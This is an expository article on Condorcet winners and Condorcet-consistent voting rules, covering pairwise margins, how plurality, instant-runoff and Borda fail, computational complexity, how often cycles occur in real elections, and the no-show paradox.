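# Condorcet-consistent voting rules and the computational cost of finding their winners

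## What is a Condorcet winner, and which voting rules always elect one?

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate when the voters compare them two at a time. If a town has three candidates for mayor, and a majority prefers Ann to Bob and a majority prefers Ann to Carl, then Ann is the Condorcet winner, even if few voters rank her first. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who argued in 1785 that such a candidate has the best claim to the office.

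Some elections have no Condorcet winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one therefore needs another way to choose in the remaining elections. Scholars have proposed dozens of such rules, which differ in whom they elect and how much work it takes to find the winner. Some require only simple arithmetic that can be done by hand, but for others nobody knows a method that stays fast as elections grow. In the late 1980s, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that the computation required can rule out the efficient use of some voting rules. Such questions are now part of computational social choice, a field that Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016) survey in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*.

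The Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull proposed voting on candidates in pairs for church elections in the late thirteenth century, five centuries before Condorcet. In one of his texts, edited and translated in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001), the electors vote on every pair of candidates, the winner of each vote gets a dot, and the person with the most dots takes office.

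### Ballots, margins and the majority graph

In an election with n voters and m candidates, each voter submits a ballot ranking all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. The full list of ballots is called the profile. A>B>C stands for a ballot with A first, B second and C third.

The margin of candidate X over candidate Y is the number of ballots that rank X above Y minus the number that rank Y above X. Only the relative order of X and Y matters in this pairwise comparison, so a voter who ranks X first and Y last counts the same as one who ranks X just above Y. If 7 of 11 voters prefer X, the margin of X over Y is 7 − 4 = 3, and the margin of Y over X is −3. The two counts add up to the number of voters, n, so all margins are odd when n is odd and even when n is even. A tie, which is a margin of zero, is therefore possible only when n is even.

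The majority graph has a point for each candidate and an arrow from X to Y whenever a majority prefers X to Y. Writing the margin on each arrow gives the weighted majority graph. When the number of voters n is odd, no pair ties, so there is an arrow between every two candidates and the graph is called a tournament. By a theorem that goes back to McGarvey (1953), any set of margins that are all odd or all even is produced by some profile, so any pattern of arrows can occur. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) states the theorem for margins in this way.

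A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, meaning that in each pairing a strict majority of voters prefers the Condorcet winner. In the majority graph, this candidate is a point with an arrow to every other point. An election can have at most one Condorcet winner. If X and Y were both Condorcet winners, more than half of the voters would prefer X to Y and more than half would prefer Y to X, so at least one voter would have both preferences, which no ranking allows.

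A weak Condorcet winner is a candidate who, against each rival, is preferred by at least half of the voters. For odd n, this is the same as being a Condorcet winner, since nobody can get exactly half. For even n, the condition is weaker, and more than one candidate can meet it. For example, if one voter ranks A>B>C and the other ranks B>A>C, A and B tie with each other and both beat C. Both are weak Condorcet winners, but neither is a strict one. The term "Condorcet winner" without "weak" means the strict kind.

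### What Condorcet consistency demands

A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, or several if there is a tie. The rule is Condorcet-consistent if it returns only the Condorcet winner for every profile that has one. Many authors call such a rule a "Condorcet extension".

Condorcet consistency doesn't restrict what a rule does in profiles without a Condorcet winner. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whose name comes first in the alphabet, would be a poor choice, but it is Condorcet-consistent. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black proposed a more sensible rule with the same structure, which uses the Borda count (a points system, explained below) instead of the alphabet.

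Most of the well-known consistent rules do not need a special clause for the Condorcet winner. They score the candidates in such a way that nobody can match one:

- Copeland's rule counts pairwise victories. A Condorcet winner has m − 1 of them, and everyone else has lost at least once.
- The maximin rule looks at each candidate's worst margin and elects the candidate for whom it is highest. A Condorcet winner's worst margin is above zero. Any other candidate has at least one below zero.
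- Dodgson's rule, the idea of the mathematician Charles Dodgson, who wrote as Lewis Carroll, counts how many swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots would turn a given candidate into a Condorcet winner. Someone who is one already needs no swaps.
- Young's rule does the same with removals of voters.
- Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking of all candidates that disagrees least with the ballots, pair by pair. A Condorcet winner always heads that ranking, because moving the Condorcet winner up from any lower place would reduce the disagreement.

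Copeland's rule is close to Llull's but differs over ties. Llull gave a dot to both candidates in a tied pair. In *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026), the variant of Copeland's rule named after Llull does the same, while the plain version gives neither candidate anything.

With only three candidates, maximin, Dodgson's rule, Young's rule and Kemeny's rule always elect the same candidates, as Brandt, Dong and Peters point out. The rules can disagree only when there are at least four candidates.

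### How plurality, instant-runoff and Borda fail

The most common voting rule, plurality, elects the candidate with the most first places. Instant-runoff voting (also called ranked-choice voting) elects a candidate who has more than half of the first places. If nobody does, the candidate with the fewest drops out, their ballots pass to the next remaining candidate listed, and the count starts again.

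Suppose 4 voters rank A>B>C, 3 rank C>B>A and 2 rank B>C>A. B beats A by 5 votes to 4 and C by 6 to 3, so B is the Condorcet winner. Plurality elects A, who has 4 first places against 3 for C and 2 for B. Instant-runoff eliminates B first, the two B ballots go to C, and C beats A 5 to 4. B loses under both rules, although no voter ranks B last, because both start by counting first places, and a candidate whom most voters rank second has few of them. A Condorcet winner can even have no first places. If there are four candidates, every voter ranks A second and the other three split the first places evenly, then A beats each rival by about two to one but is the first eliminated under instant-runoff.

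Real elections have probably also failed to elect a Condorcet winner. In 2009, Burlington, Vermont, elected Kiss as mayor by instant-runoff. Wright was the plurality leader, but by one analysis that the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* cites, a third candidate, Montroll, was the Condorcet winner. The city then abandoned the system. France elects its president in two rounds, with the top two candidates from the first round meeting in the second. In 2012, the centrist François Bayrou came fifth in the first round, yet survey data suggest that he may have been the Condorcet winner. This case is less certain because the conclusion depends on how one corrects for bias in the sample.

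Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary and opponent of Condorcet, wanted to use the whole ballot. With m candidates, the Borda count gives a candidate m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last. Suppose 3 ballots rank A>B>C and 2 rank B>C>A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2 and has a majority of the first places. But A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and B gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7, so Borda elects B.

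The pairwise counts explain this result, because a candidate's Borda score is the total number of votes it gets across all its pairwise contests. A gets 3 votes against B and 3 against C, for a total of 6. B gets 2 against A and 5 against C, for a total of 7. B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A under Borda, whereas the Condorcet winner depends only on who wins each contest.

*Voting Methods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which neither the Borda count nor plurality elects the Condorcet winner, C. C beats B by only 11 to 10. The Borda count elects B, with 44 points to C's 38, and plurality elects A, who loses every pairwise contest.

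A positional scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot, never more for a lower place than for a higher one, and more for first place than for last. Plurality, for example, gives 1, 0, …, 0. No positional scoring rule, including Borda's, is Condorcet-consistent. Five ballots are enough to prove this, two of A>B>C and one each of B>A>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. A is the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by 3 votes to 2. But A and B each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so they get the same score under any positional scoring rule, and A cannot win alone. The same proof works for more candidates if the extra names are added at the bottom of all five ballots.

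A tie-breaking rule could settle this tie in A's favour, but it could not help A in the following election with eleven voters. Let 4 vote A>B>C, 3 vote B>C>A, 2 vote B>A>C and 2 vote C>A>B. A beats each rival by 6 to 5. B has five first places to A's four, the same number of second places, and one fewer last place, so B scores strictly higher than A under every positional scoring rule. Brandt, Dong and Peters report that no smaller election has a Condorcet winner that is strictly outscored under all such rules at once.

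In 1785, Condorcet gave an example in which the Condorcet winner loses under any rule that awards points by rank and gives more for first place than for second. Among 81 voters, A beat B by 41 to 40 and also beat C. But B had 39 first places and 31 seconds, while A had 31 firsts and 39 seconds, and each had 11 last places, so B scores higher than A under any such rule.

Borda's count nevertheless comes closer to Condorcet consistency than other scoring rules, and a small change makes it consistent. Ranking candidates by the sum of their margins over all rivals gives the same order as ranking them by Borda points. Across all candidates, these sums add up to zero, because each margin appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins and so is always above average. A candidate who loses every pairwise contest has only negative margins, so they are always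 below average and can never win a Borda count. Borda's count is the only scoring rule with that guarantee, according to *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026).

Borda's rule can be made Condorcet-consistent by using its scores to eliminate candidates. Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest score, recomputes the scores among those who remain, and repeats. Nanson's rule removes every candidate whose score is not above the average, and repeats. A Condorcet winner survives each round and is still a Condorcet winner among the survivors, so both rules are Condorcet-consistent. Of the Condorcet-consistent rules that eliminate by Borda score, Baldwin's removes the fewest candidates and Nanson's the most (*Recursive Borda Aggregation*, 2026).

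### An election with no Condorcet winner

Condorcet-consistent rules can disagree only when there is no Condorcet winner. The following election, with 11 voters and four candidates, is the test case for all of them.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | A>B>C>D |
| 4 | D>A>B>C |
| 3 | C>B>D>A |
| 1 | C>D>B>A |

The 7 voters in the first two groups rank A above B, and the other 4 rank B above A, so A's margin over B is 7 − 4 = 3. The same subtraction gives the margins for the other five pairs. Each row of the next table shows one candidate's margins over the others.

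| | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| **B** | −3 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **C** | −3 | −3 | – | 3 |
| **D** | 5 | −1 | −3 | – |

Every row has a negative number, so each candidate loses to at least one other. A loses to D, B to A, C to A and B, and D to B and C. The majority graph contains a majority cycle, a closed chain of victories in which A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A.

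Five of the six arrows fit the order A, B, C, D. The sixth, from D to A, runs against it and has the largest margin. It is debatable whether the five should outweigh the one, and the Condorcet-consistent rules disagree about who wins. Rules that are not Condorcet-consistent also disagree. Plurality ties C and D with four first places each, instant-runoff elects C, and Borda ties A, B and D at 17 points, with C on 15.

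### How to measure the work of finding a winner

With eleven voters, one can find the winner under any of these rules by trying out possibilities. Whether that still works for larger elections is a question for computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, and the standard one for voting is the winner problem: given a profile and a candidate, does that candidate win under a particular rule?

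An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. In exponential time, by contrast, each small addition to the input multiplies the work. For an input of size 60, a computer that does a billion steps a second finishes a method with 60³ (216,000) steps in a fraction of a millisecond, but needs more than 36 years for one with 2⁶⁰ steps. Complexity theorists therefore treat polynomial time as the "touchstone of feasibility", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. This is a rough, worst-case standard based on the hardest input of each size, so a problem without a fast general method may still have many easy instances.

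NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers can be checked quickly given the right evidence. One example is whether a road map with one-way streets allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Finding such a trip may take a long search, but checking a proposed one is quick. coNP is the class of problems whose no-answers can be checked quickly in the same way. The question of whether a map has *no* such round trip is in coNP, since a single trip shows that the answer is no, but it is hard to imagine short evidence for a yes.

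Computer scientists compare two problems using a reduction, a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of the first problem into an instance of the second with the same answer. A fast method for the second problem would then give a fast method for the first, so the second is at least as hard. To show that finding the winner under some rule is hard, they start from a problem already known to be hard, such as the round trip, and build for each map an election in which a certain candidate wins exactly when the trip exists.

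A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The round-trip problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. A proof that a rule's winner problem is NP-hard is therefore strong evidence, though not conclusive, that no algorithm solves it quickly for every election.

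Finding the winner seems to be harder still under some voting rules. Suppose a rule elects the candidate with the lowest score, and that "is candidate X's score at most k?" is a question in NP. One piece of evidence is enough to show that X's score is at most 5, but X wins only if no rival has a score of 4 or less, which is a coNP claim. With a helper who answers NP questions instantly, one could submit a list of questions covering every candidate and every possible k, then work out the winner from the answers. Theta-2-p, or parallel access to NP, is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve in this way, with all the questions asked at once. The class stays the same if the algorithm instead asks questions one at a time, choosing each based on earlier answers, as long as it asks only a few (about ten for an input of size 1,000 and about twenty for a million).

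Theta-2-p contains both NP and coNP, and its hardest problems, called Theta-2-p-complete, are very probably harder than any in NP or coNP. PSPACE lies far above Theta-2-p and consists of the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

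## Why do some elections have no Condorcet winner, and how often does that happen?

An election with only three voters and three candidates can lack a Condorcet winner. Suppose the ballots are A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. A beats B by 2 votes to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and C beats A by 2 to 1. Whichever candidate is elected, two of the three voters would prefer the same rival. Condorcet described this situation, now called Condorcet's paradox, in 1785. Scholars then neglected it for nearly 150 years, until Duncan Black and the economist Kenneth Arrow revived it around 1950, according to *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025).

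Each voter in the example who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The majority can break this pattern because it consists of different voters for each pair. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Only voter 1 is in both groups and so has to prefer A to C, while the other two prefer C to A.

The same reasoning applies to any number of voters. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with more than half of the votes. Two groups that each contain more than half of the voters must share at least one person, so someone prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks them A>B>C. Likewise, someone ranks them B>C>A and someone ranks them C>A>B. Every cycle of three candidates therefore requires ballots with all three of Condorcet's rankings. In the cycle of A, B and D in the eleven-voter test election, three voters rank these candidates A>B>D, three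 B>D>A and four D>A>B.

### Any pattern of majorities can occur

McGarvey proved that every majority graph comes from some profile by showing how to construct one. The construction adds two voters for each arrow from X to Y. The first ranks X, then Y, then all the other candidates in some order. The second ranks the other candidates in the reverse of that order, then X, then Y. Both prefer X to Y, which adds 2 to X's margin over Y, and their preferences cancel out on every other pair. The final margin is therefore 2 in the direction of each arrow, and zero where there is no arrow.

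For the cycle of A, B and C, the recipe gives six ballots, two copies of each of Condorcet's three. With m candidates and an arrow between every pair, it needs m(m − 1) voters, and *What majority decisions are possible* gives the same number.

Debord extended the result in 1987 to margins of any size, provided that they are all odd or all even. If the margins are even, the same construction works with more pairs of voters, so a margin of 6 takes three pairs. If they are odd, the construction starts with a single voter, who can have any ranking. This voter contributes +1 or −1 to every margin, so the remaining differences are even and pairs of voters can make them up. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) gives both theorems and both constructions. Complexity proofs rely on these theorems because anyone who needs an election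 with particular margins can just write down the margins.

A small group of voters cannot produce every tournament. The McGarvey number of a tournament, a term from *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), is the smallest number of voters who can produce it. This number is always odd, because if an even number of voters produces a tournament, every victory is by at least two votes, and any one voter can leave without changing a result. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) gives a tournament that five voters cannot produce. It has 23 candidates, each of whom beats exactly eleven others.

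### What prevents cycles

Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot arise when the ballots are single-peaked. Ballots are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed in a line, for example from left to right in politics, so that each voter has a favourite and likes the candidates on either side of it less the further away they are.

When an odd number of voters with single-peaked ballots are lined up by the position of their favourites, the middle voter's favourite, M, is the Condorcet winner. The middle voter and everyone to that voter's right have favourites at M or to its right, so they all rank M above any candidate to its left. They are a majority, so M beats every candidate to its left. The mirror image of this argument shows that M beats every candidate to its right. If M drops out, the remaining ballots are still single-peaked, so there is a new Condorcet winner among the rest. Repeating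 this puts all the candidates in order, with no cycles. With an even number of voters there are two middle voters, and the argument guarantees only a weak Condorcet winner.

Condorcet's three ballots are not single-peaked for any ordering of the candidates. If they were, no ballot would rank the middle candidate last, but A, B and C each come last on one ballot.

The economist Amartya Sen found a more general condition in 1966. It requires that any three candidates include one whom no voter ranks first of the three, one whom no voter ranks second, or one whom no voter ranks last. A cycle of three requires all of Condorcet's rankings, which together put every candidate in every place, so the condition rules it out. When no pair ties, the condition also rules out longer cycles. If A beats B and B beats C in a longer cycle, then either C beats A, which makes a cycle of three, or A beats C, and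 leaving out B gives a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three. Sets of rankings that guarantee a Condorcet winner in this way are called Condorcet domains (*Winning in the Limit*, 2026).

Single-crossing ballots also prevent cycles. Ballots are single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for any two candidates X and Y, everyone who prefers X is on one side and everyone who prefers Y is on the other. Voters choosing among tax plans might line up this way by income. If the middle voter prefers X to Y, so does everyone on at least one side, and together with the middle voter they form a majority. The majority therefore agrees with the middle voter on every pair of candidates, so its ranking is the same as that voter's ballot.

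Whatever the individual rankings look like, there is no cycle if the winner of every pairwise contest has more than two thirds of the votes. To see why, suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with more than 2n/3 of the n votes. The three results then have more than 2n supporters in total, counting each voter once for every result they agree with. But no ranking puts A above B, B above C and C above A, so each voter agrees with at most two of the results and the total is at most 2n, which is a contradiction. The bound cannot be lower, because Condorcet's example has a cycle in which every majority is exactly two thirds. Strong enough support on each pair also makes the outcome easy to find under Kemeny's rule.

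### If all rankings are equally likely

The oldest way to estimate how often cycles occur is to assume that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption "impartial culture".

With three voters and three candidates, each voter has 6 possible rankings, so there are 6³ = 216 profiles. A cycle occurs only when the voters hold Condorcet's three rankings, one each, or their three reversals. The first voter can have any of the 6 rankings, and the others must then have the remaining two rankings from the same set, in either order. That makes 6 × 2 = 12 cyclic profiles, or one in 18. *The Australian Vote* (2025) gives the same count.

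For a very large electorate, the chance of a Condorcet winner among three candidates follows from A's two margins. Each ballot adds +1 or −1 to A's margin over B, and +1 or −1 to A's margin over C. The two signs agree if A is first or last on the ballot, which happens two thirds of the time, and differ if A is in the middle. The correlation between the two margins is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. With many voters the margins follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and the standard formula for two such quantities makes both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 30.4%. B and C have the same chance as A, and there is never more than one Condorcet winner, so the chance that there is one is

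3/4 + (3/2π)·arcsin(1/3) ≈ 91.2%.

A Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of candidates grows. The limit formula in Pittel's *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) works out to a probability of about 82% with four candidates and 51% with ten. Pittel proved that the probability goes to zero as candidates are added, provided that the number of voters is much larger than the fourth power of the number of candidates.

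With a fixed number of voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner also goes to zero as the number of candidates, m, grows. Researchers conjectured this in 1968, and Robert May later proved it, but the rate for five or more voters was unknown until Sauermann (2022) found it in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*. For 2k − 1 voters, the chance shrinks in proportion to m^(−(k−1)/k). For three voters it is about 2.78/√m, so quadrupling the number of candidates roughly halves the chance.

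A candidate must rank very near the top of most ballots to beat a large number of rivals. Suppose X is at the edge of the top 5% on each of three ballots. A rival beats X by ranking above X on at least two of them, which has a probability of about 0.7%. With 1,000 rivals, about seven will beat X.

### Why real voters differ from random ones

When voters are equally likely to choose any ranking, each pairwise contest is as close as a long series of coin tosses, and chance decides the winner. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, call this model a "worst-case" environment for unusual outcomes.

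In a large electorate, even a little agreement among voters can make a Condorcet winner very likely. In a model that Williamson and Sargent introduced in 1967, a small fraction of the voters share one ranking and everyone else picks a ranking at random. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) reports that the chance of having no Condorcet winner then goes to zero as the electorate grows, however small the fraction. With a million voters, a margin due to chance alone is typically around 1,000 votes. If 1% of the voters share a ranking, they add 10,000 votes to the margin of the candidate they rank higher in every pairwise contest.

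A common opinion among voters has to be a ranking to make a Condorcet winner more likely. Sauermann showed that a Condorcet winner can be less likely than when all rankings are equally likely, which some authors had believed was the worst case. Suppose each voter picks at random among only the m rankings made by repeatedly moving the top candidate of a fixed list to the bottom. With three candidates, these are Condorcet's three ballots, ABC, BCA and CAB. Three voters then produce a Condorcet winner with probability 7/9, compared with 17/18 when all rankings are equally likely. As voters are added, the probability falls to zero, whereas under equal likelihood it approaches 91.2%. Sauermann proved that no other way of drawing ballots independently from one distribution gives a lower probability.

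Whether cycles are common therefore depends on what voters actually think, which only data can answer.

### How often real elections lack a Condorcet winner

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, a paper that proposes a new Condorcet-consistent rule, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots.

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
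|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% | 9* | 33* |
| United States | 538 | 99.63% | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.69% | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 100% | 6 | 48,475 |

*Polls with a Condorcet winner only.

The American collection has 510 contests for public office from 2004 to 2024 and 28 officer elections of the American Psychological Association. Two of these 538 elections lack a Condorcet winner, as do 14 of the 1,070 in Scotland. Most Scottish wards elect several councillors at once, and parties often field more than one candidate, which may produce more close pairings than single-seat races have.

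A candidate with more than half of the first-place votes is automatically the Condorcet winner, so including such elections raises the share that have one. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) studies 182 American elections in which no candidate had a first-round majority, and 181 of them still had a Condorcet winner.

The online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. Several differences from public elections make Condorcet winners less common in these polls. Nine options produce 36 pairwise contests, and with about 33 ballots, a few voters can change the result of many of them. A tie at the top can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, so the 26% of polls without one may include some that have no cycle. The options also may not fall along anything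 like a left-right line. Still, Condorcet winners are much more common in these polls than they would be by chance, since a large electorate of random voters would have one among nine options only a little more than half of the time.

Few countries use ranked ballots for national elections, so the evidence on those elections has to come from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella used post-election surveys of 253 elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties where the ratings were equal, and compared the options in pairs. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They also drew 10,000 random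 resamples from each survey, and in 198 of the parliamentary elections none of these produced a cycle.

Barbaro and Kurella found that people give lower ratings to parties further from their own left-right position, which is enough to keep the middle party of any three from coming last very often. This makes a Condorcet winner likely even though ballots in a large survey are not all single-peaked, since almost every possible ranking turns up. In the Dutch election of 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three closely matched parties, and fewer than 20% put the centrist one, D66, last. D66 was the Condorcet winner with 12% of the actual vote.

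Surveys are less reliable for identifying the Condorcet winner. For France in 2012, this survey indicates that François Hollande was the Condorcet winner and that François Bayrou lost every pairwise contest, whereas the survey evidence mentioned earlier suggested that Bayrou might have beaten everybody. In their review of earlier research, Barbaro and Kurella found only two national elections that probably had a cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the United States' in 2016.

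### The cycles in Minneapolis and Oakland

The first known American public election without a Condorcet winner was for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council in November 2021. McCune and McCune (2021) calculated the pairwise counts in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*. Three of the five candidates had a realistic chance. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 4,324 votes to 4,098, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. The city used instant-runoff voting, so Gordon was eliminated for having the fewest first-place votes of the three, and Worlobah won by 19 votes.

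The second was the November 2022 election for a school board seat in Oakland, California. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) reports that Pecolia Manigo beat Mike Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322, Nick Resnick beat Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165. Resnick took office first because a wrong software setting left out ballots whose first rank was blank or a write-in, which eliminated Hutchinson instead of Manigo in the first round. The county found the error in late December, Resnick resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023.

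Todd and Volić get slightly different margins for both elections, but the same two cycles.

### What incomplete ballots do to the figures

The theory so far assumes that everyone ranks every candidate, but many real voters do not. Some choose to stop early, and others are limited by the ballot. In Minneapolis, for example, a voter can rank only three candidates, however many are running. Such limits made a complete ranking impossible in 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections.

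Researchers usually treat candidates a voter does not rank as tied for last, as Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023) do in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*. Such a ballot counts for a ranked candidate against an unranked one, but does not count between two unranked ones. In these data, "X beats Y" therefore means that more voters put X above Y than Y above X, though those voters may be fewer than half of the total. In Minneapolis, Gordon beat Worlobah with 3,708 votes out of about 8,900.

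Both American cycles depend on ballots of this kind. In Minneapolis, 1,572 voters ranked Arab but neither of the other two leading candidates, so their ballots did not count in the contest between Gordon and Worlobah, which Gordon won by 73 votes. If they had favoured Worlobah by 74 votes or more, she would have been the Condorcet winner. In Oakland, 3,740 voters ranked only Resnick, and Manigo led Hutchinson by 48 votes. If those voters had split 51 to 49 in Hutchinson's favour and nothing else had changed, he would have beaten both rivals. McCune considers the Oakland cycle the cleaner of the two, because voters there could rank all three candidates.

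Incomplete ballots can hide or create a cycle, so it is hard to tell whether they bias the overall rates up or down. Barbaro and Kurella tested the effect in their surveys, where respondents often left a party unrated. They first ranked unrated parties last, then instead gave each one its median rating from other respondents. The change sometimes produced a different Condorcet winner, but cycles remained about as rare.

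## Should a Condorcet winner always be elected?

Hardly anyone disputes majority rule when there are two candidates. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and always responds when a voter moves towards one of them. The Condorcet criterion, also called Condorcet consistency, extends majority rule to elections with more than two candidates.

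Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, motivates the Condorcet winner criterion by imagining candidates who drop out or join. If the winner of every two-way contest can lose the full election, the result may depend on which losing candidates stayed in the race. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries. Of every 100 voters, 40 rank Trump>Kasich>Rubio, 25 rank Rubio>Kasich>Trump and 35 rank Kasich>Trump>Rubio. Plurality elects Trump, but without Rubio, Kasich would beat him 60 to 40. A Condorcet-consistent rule elects Kasich either way, because a loser's withdrawal doesn't change the pairwise contests among the remaining candidates.

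This protection fails when the candidates form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and the rule elects A. If B withdraws, C wins the remaining contest, so B was a spoiler. There is a spoiler whichever of the three the rule elects.

The criterion also makes the result stable. If anyone but the Condorcet winner takes office, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the officeholder, and as Brandt, Dong and Peters point out, that majority could coordinate to overturn the result. No majority prefers any single rival to a Condorcet winner. But a Condorcet winner may be nobody's favourite, as in the earlier example where every voter ranks A second. Everyone there would rather have somebody else, but no majority agrees on whom.

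### The no-show paradox

A voter should never get a worse winner by voting than by staying home. A rule that guarantees this satisfies participation, and a violation is called a no-show paradox. Positional scoring rules satisfy participation, given a fixed order for breaking ties, because a ballot never gives a candidate more points than one ranked above it. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described the paradox in 1983 for instant-runoff voting. In *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (1988), Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet-consistent rule violates participation when there are at least four candidates and at least 25 voters.

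A short proof, adapted from Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, needs 17 voters. Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule always picks a single winner and satisfies participation. Ten people vote first:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | A>B>D>C |
| 2 | D>C>A>B |
| 3 | B>D>C>A |
| 3 | C>A>B>D |

A beats B by 4, B beats D by 6, D beats C by 4 and C beats A by 6, while A ties with D and B ties with C. Swapping A with D and B with C gives the same ten ballots. It is therefore enough to consider a rule that elects A or B, since the same argument with the names swapped covers C and D.

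Now two voters with the ballot A>B>C>D join. Voting must not hurt either of them, so the winner is still A or B.

- If it is A, let three more people join with A>C>B>D. Their favourite was already winning, so A must still win. But C now beats A, B and D by one vote each, and the rule has to elect C.
- If it is B, let five more people join with B>A>C>D. B must still win, but A now beats B and C by one vote each and D by seven, so the rule has to elect A.

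Either way the rule breaks one of its two promises. Extra candidates at the bottom of every ballot do not help.

Brandt, Geist and Peters found the exact number of voters by computer. They expressed the existence of a suitable rule for n voters as a long list of true-or-false conditions and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the conditions or establishes that there are none. The solver found that no suitable rule exists for twelve voters, and the researchers extracted a proof that people can check by hand. For eleven voters and four candidates, the solver produced a working rule, a table that assigns a winner to each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins and picks a maximin winner in 99.8% of them. Familiar rules fail with fewer voters. With four candidates, any rule that always picks a maximin winner already fails with seven voters, and Kemeny's rule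 fails with four, however ties are broken.

With three candidates, maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order avoids the no-show paradox. Suppose a voter with the ballot X>Y>Z joins. X's worst margin rises by 1, Z's falls by 1, and Y's rises or falls by 1. If X was winning, X still wins, because no other candidate's worst margin rises by more than X's. If Y was winning, Z cannot overtake Y, because Y's worst margin falls by no more than Z's. If Z was winning, the result cannot get worse for the voter, who ranks Z last.

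With four candidates, adding a ballot can help the candidate it ranks third and hurt the one it ranks second. Among the ten voters above, B and C tie under maximin, each with a worst margin of −4. Suppose the tie goes to B. Adding a single ballot A>B>C>D moves B's worst margin to −5 and C's to −3, so C wins, even though the new voter prefers B to C.

How much the no-show paradox matters depends on how often elections lack a Condorcet winner. Suppose there is a Condorcet winner both when everyone votes and when some group abstains. If X wins when everyone votes and the group prefers Y, then Y does even worse against X without the group's votes, so Y cannot be the new winner. The paradox therefore requires that there be no Condorcet winner in at least one of the two cases, and evidence from real elections suggests that this is rare. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional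 Preferences* (2026) proves that no group can gain by abstaining under a Condorcet-consistent rule when ballots are single-crossing, as others had shown for single-peaked ballots. Under instant-runoff voting, groups can gain by abstaining even with such ballots, and in the paper's simulations voters at the two ends of the spectrum have the most reason to abstain.

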